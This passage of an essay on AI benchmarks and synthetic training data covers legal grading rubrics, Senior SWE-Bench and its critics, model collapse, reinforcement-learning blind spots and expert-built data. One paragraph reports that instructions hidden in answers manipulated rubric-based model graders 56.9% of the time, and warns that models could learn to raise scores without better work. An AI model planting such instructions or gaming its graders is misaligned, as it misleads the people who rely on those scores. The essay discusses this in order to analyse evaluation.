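There are good reasons to keep using rubrics. The better answers tended to be longer, and the lawyers may have preferred them for their length. After a follow-up with 300 pairs in which the weaker answer was rewritten to reverse the difference in length, the team estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. A review of research on legal grading, *SoK* (2026), adds that the prompts made answers better or worse in every respect at once. Real answers differ in which issues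 they cover. Rubrics are good at detecting those differences, and they also show why an answer lost points.

*SoK* also describes a worse failure, from a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A model grader gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens.

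Graders can also be manipulated. *SoK* reports that attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time, on average, against rubric-based graders. This matters more if developers also use the test items for training, as Ratner expects, because a model could learn to raise its scores without giving better answers.

Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-built benchmarks saturate more slowly, but that doesn't settle how to grade the answers. Experts can write excellent questions and still produce a rubric that does a poor job of distinguishing good answers from weaker ones.

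### Senior SWE-Bench and its critic

Programming has the opposite problem, because its automatic tests are reliable but miss a lot. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of poor formatting, missing tests or low quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests. They didn't know who had written the fixes, and they would have rejected many of them.

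Snorkel led the development of Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark meant to catch such code, with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from real changes to 12 open-source projects, and half of the tasks are secret. The instructions read like a message from a colleague. Because an agent can meet a vague request in many ways, another model writes some of the tests to fit each solution, following an expert's recipe.

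A "tasteful solve" must work and pass several quality checks. Model judges score it against a rubric and compare it with the original programmer's solution, and it must be less than twice as long as that solution. The current leader, Opus 5.5, produces working code 61.8% of the time but a tasteful solve only 39.3% of the time, so more than a third of its working solutions fail the quality checks.

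In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about measurement, says the benchmark's checks are arbitrary and its results are close to meaningless. He doesn't mention Ratner, and he describes the benchmark's first version, which ran each model once and used a single judge.

He first argues that nobody has a good way to sample all the programming people do, so a single summary score mostly reflects which tasks the designers chose. When he checked another benchmark, DeepSWE, only about one task in 113 resembled anything he had done in the past year.

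Results that Snorkel published later support him. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%. Each solved 33 tasks, but all three had only 13 in common, so one of them could easily suit a company's work much better than the others. Luu's objection leads to a conclusion close to Ratner's own advice, which is to build tests for each particular use.

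Luu also objects to the length limit. On one task, the original solution had 61 lines, so a 121-line solution passed, but a 122-line one would have failed. On another, the original programmer replaced one line, which counts as two changed lines, so a solution could change at most three. Opus 4.7 wrote what looked to Luu like the same fix, but its solution failed because it spread the fix over several lines to make it easier to read.

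Luu's most serious evidence concerns the judge. He had a coding agent regrade two models' solutions ten times with the same judge model, Sonnet 4.6. The verdict on whether a solution was tasteful differed from the official one 23% of the time. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the number of solutions rated tasteful fell by more than half for both models. The share of tasks a model "solves" therefore depends heavily on the judge, though comparisons between models may depend on it less.

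Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the benchmark, explained its design to a reading group in July. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), he argues that tests written in advance usually force designers to spell out every detail, which leaves the agent little to decide. He accepts some randomness in the grading so that the instructions can be realistic. He also says the quality threshold is low, equivalent to passing any work graded above a D. To check that the tasks were possible, his team gave agents versions with hints, and the agents solved all but about five. This suggests that many failures come from missing knowledge or judgment rather than broken tasks.

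On 30 July, Ehrenberg announced changes in response to user feedback, without naming Luu. Snorkel now runs each model three times and averages the scores of two judges, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it has kept the limit on length. Ehrenberg reports that repeated grading of the same solution has become more consistent, but he gives no figure to compare with Luu's 23%.

The changes also reversed the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus had led by 25.0% to 24.4%, which Luu found implausible. On the revised leaderboard, Sol leads by 34.7% to 30.5%. Snorkel had changed the number of runs, the judges and the set of tasks it counted, but not the two models.

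## Can AI models make their own training and test data?

Expert-written tasks are slow and expensive to make. If a model could write good tasks and grade the answers by itself, developers would have little reason to pay experts such as lawyers, or Snorkel, to do it. Ratner thinks models can't do this alone. On Chain of Thought, he compared a model making its own data to a student who knows nothing about ancient Sumerian theology and has to write the curriculum and the test, then teach himself. A model's own data won't fill its blind spots, just as the student can't put what he doesn't know into the curriculum.

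Ratner says model-generated data has value only if there is "some human expertise, some new expertise getting put in". These are different requirements, since new input could come from a person, a stronger model, a set of documents or a program that runs code. There is much better evidence that new input is needed than that it must come from a human expert.

### Ratner's exceptions

Ratner accepts two uses of synthetic data, which is data generated by a model rather than written or collected by people. One is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes a simple case. The smaller model, Qwen, answered in Thai when asked for Lao. After training on the larger model's Lao translations, it reached 93% of the larger model's score and could still translate Thai. Together AI fixed this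 weakness without hiring a Lao translator, although the larger model must have learned Lao from text that people wrote.

Ratner has worked on distillation himself. His author page at Snorkel AI lists a 2023 paper on training small models with the help of larger ones, so this exception isn't new. The paper doesn't show whether he has become more or less sceptical of other synthetic data since then.

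His other exception is self-supervision, which he says "can help a little bit". The term usually means training a model to predict missing or upcoming parts of existing text. Developers already build language models that way, so he must mean something narrower, probably a model learning from its own output. The podcast's show notes call self-supervision a "dead end" outside narrow cases, but he didn't use that phrase in the interview.

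### Experts with machines

Ratner also says that data made the old way, by paying a huge crowd to label traffic lights red or green, no longer has value. Hiring experts instead isn't enough, because even they may guess wrong about where a model will fail. Snorkel therefore runs agents on early drafts of its tasks to see how the agents fail, and it uses AI to speed up the experts' work at every stage.

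Ratner estimates that review takes 40% to 50% of the time spent creating a data point or an environment at Snorkel. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, describes four of the checks: a task must be possible, it must take real work, its logic must behave as intended, and its environment must run reliably. Snorkel's software tests for all four, so his estimate doesn't show how much of the review needs a person.

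### Model collapse

The best-known warning about synthetic data is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output for several generations. The text got steadily worse, and a passage about medieval church towers ended up as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

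A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose a model estimates the average and spread of people's heights from *n* measurements and generates *n* new heights from those estimates, and the next model learns only from those. Very tall and very short people are rare, so a sample easily misses them. If the heights follow a bell curve and each model uses the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, each round multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*). With 100 heights, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original.

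This result depends on throwing the real data away. In the *Nature* paper, keeping a tenth of the original text made the damage much smaller. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. In a simple regression model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the error stays below about 1.64 (π²/6) times its starting value, however many generations follow.

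Choosing which synthetic examples to keep also helps. *Escaping Collapse* (Babakniya, 2025) analyses how much curation a model needs to keep improving. The analysis borrows from boosting, which builds an accurate classifier out of very weak ones by concentrating on the examples they get wrong. In the experiments, focusing labelling on the hardest examples improved performance. This fits Ratner's view that experts should work where models fail, but it also suggests that developers may need fewer experts, which would be against data sellers' commercial interests.

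### Can a model learn what it has never got right?

Ratner's argument is about models gaining abilities, so research on reinforcement learning tests it more directly than research on collapse, which is about losing them. In a common method called GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that task. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, all *G* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. With a 1% chance of success and eight attempts, that probability is 92%.

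*MAG* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, ran into this problem. Ten attempts at ordinary GRPO produced no lasting gain, because the agent never succeeded at most of the tasks. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 try the 407 training tasks and added its successful runs, which covered 139 tasks, to the training. In Ratner's terms, they got the missing knowledge from a stronger model.

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) sorts a model's errors by how close the model came to the right answer. GRPO mostly removed errors that less random sampling or a majority vote over several tries would also have removed. It did not help with problems where the model never produced the right answer. This result comes close to directly measuring the blind spots Ratner describes.

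But training can shrink a model's blind spots. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes a small model trained on simulated household chores. Before training, it had failed 40 of the test tasks 64 times each. After ordinary GRPO training, it solved 27 of those 40 at least once in four tries, and an improved method raised that to 36.

Some of those tasks were probably never true blind spots, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 64 times in a row about half the time. The model may also have carried over skills from chores it could already do. Unlike Ratner's student, who starts with no knowledge at all, a language model usually knows something related that it can build on.

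### When a program checks the answers

The strongest counterexample to Ratner is self-play, in which a model sets problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues took an already trained language model and gave it no further human-written problems. The model wrote a short Python program and an input for it, and a computer ran the program to get the output. The researchers then hid one of these three parts. The model had to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program, and Python checked its answer.

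The model also earned a reward for setting good problems. The reward for each problem was the share of the model's attempts that failed, but problems it always or never solved earned nothing. This kept the problems hard but solvable. A coding model with seven billion parameters improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on average across programming and mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code.

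Python reliably checked every answer, which the model could not do alone, so Ratner is right that something has to come from outside. But no expert wrote or marked the problems, so his claim that data is worthless without human expertise is wrong for this kind of programming. He could count the people who designed Python as the experts, but then the claim would be too weak to justify hiring anyone. The reward rule also shows a limit of self-play, which works on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Problems the model cannot solve at all earn no reward.

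A legal memo cannot be checked by running it, as code can, but some companies are trying to train models on such work. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on synthesised tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, each with its own grading standard. The model's score rose by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks.

In November 2026, the startup Noeri reported a much larger lead in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs*. An open model trained with Noeri's self-improvement loop scored 40.5% on Harvey's benchmark for legal agents, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18.5%. However, the loop adapts a model to a customer's own problem, and even when a loop runs by itself, people can still supply the tasks and grading criteria.

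### Office work written by models

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that professional tasks invented freely by a language model look plausible but resemble one another and have little to do with real work. *GraphForge* (2026) describes the same problem, with tasks drifting towards common occupations and generic jobs. Both projects countered it with O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations.

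WorkGenesis also starts each task from real files on the public web. A model called GLM-5.2 adds any missing documents, then writes the request and a rubric. An agent tries the task, and the system attributes each lost point to the agent, the task or the rubric. It repairs faulty tasks and rubrics, and starts again if three rounds don't fix them.

The team trained a smaller model on 20,000 of GLM-5.2's attempts at these tasks. The smaller model's score on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. *WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) used 112,686 constructed tasks in 612 occupations and also reported large gains, with diminishing returns as the data grew.

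Ratner could fairly call both projects distillation, because the smaller models learned from a teacher's work. He could add that people wrote the files and the catalogue. Patel, in a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, similarly traces what models learn from synthetic data to the knowledge people use to generate and filter it. But this defence doesn't help Snorkel much, because public files and a government catalogue are free, and neither project had to ask an expert to write each task.

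Expert data may still improve a model more per task. Mercor (2026), which sells such data, says that fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled another model's score on APEX-Agents. WorkGenesis used 20,000 tasks for a similar proportional gain. The two teams used different models and training methods, so the twenty-to-one ratio is only suggestive. A developer would also want to know the price of each task.

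Evidence also comes from the investment firm Bridgewater, which doesn't sell training data. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Bridgewater trained a model on experts' labels to pick out financial documents that matter to investors. It outperformed leading general models at a fraction of the cost. Experts' judgment about what matters may be what public files leave out.

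Ratner's argument is strongest for test data. A training set can contain some bad tasks and still be useful, but in a test every wrong answer key distorts the score. If a model gets an accounting rule wrong, it may write the mistake into the rubric, repeat it in its answer and give itself full marks. A repair system run by the same model could also miss the mistake. WorkGenesis relied on professionals for its test data, since it measured its success on benchmarks such as APEX-Agents, whose tasks came from bankers, consultants and lawyers.

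### Snorkel's own experiment

In November 2026 Snorkel tested its expert data. *Training agents for professional work when success is rare*, by Snorkel researcher Mehdi Fatemi, reports results on *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based those tasks on their real work. The experiment used the 220-task "gold set".

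Snorkel trained the model Qwen3.8-27B on 1,105 tasks from GDPval+, a collection the company sells. Snorkel AI says each task contains a request, reference files, an expert's solution and a weighted rubric, and would take a person five to ten hours on average. The model made about 102,000 attempts in training, or roughly 92 per task. Snorkel AI reports that the model's pass rate on the gold set rose from 31.9% to 40.7%. A model judge also preferred its work to a human expert's in 44.0% of comparisons, up from 36.4%.

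The 8.8-point rise in the pass rate is probably real. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, but it should be smaller here because both versions of the model attempted the same 220 tasks.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Snorkel credits the combination of expert-built training material and, apparently, its own variant of GRPO. Its summary doesn't include a run that trained the same model by the same method on model-written tasks. The experiment therefore shows that expert-built tasks can improve a model, but not that they work better than cheaper, model-written ones.

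GDPval+ also closely follows GDPval's format. Ratner warns about overfitting, and some of the gain could come from learning to produce the kind of file that scores well on GDPval. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), from the rival data company Surge AI, is a better test of whether gains from training carry over to other tasks. After training in a simulated business built by experts, a model improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks of the same kind and gained between 4.5% and 7.4% on three unrelated benchmarks.

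Surge's result suggests that expert-built data can teach skills that carry over, but it too lacks a comparison with model-written tasks. A fair comparison would require spending the same amount on each kind of task, training a copy of the same model on each set by the same method, and testing both copies on work that resembles neither set.
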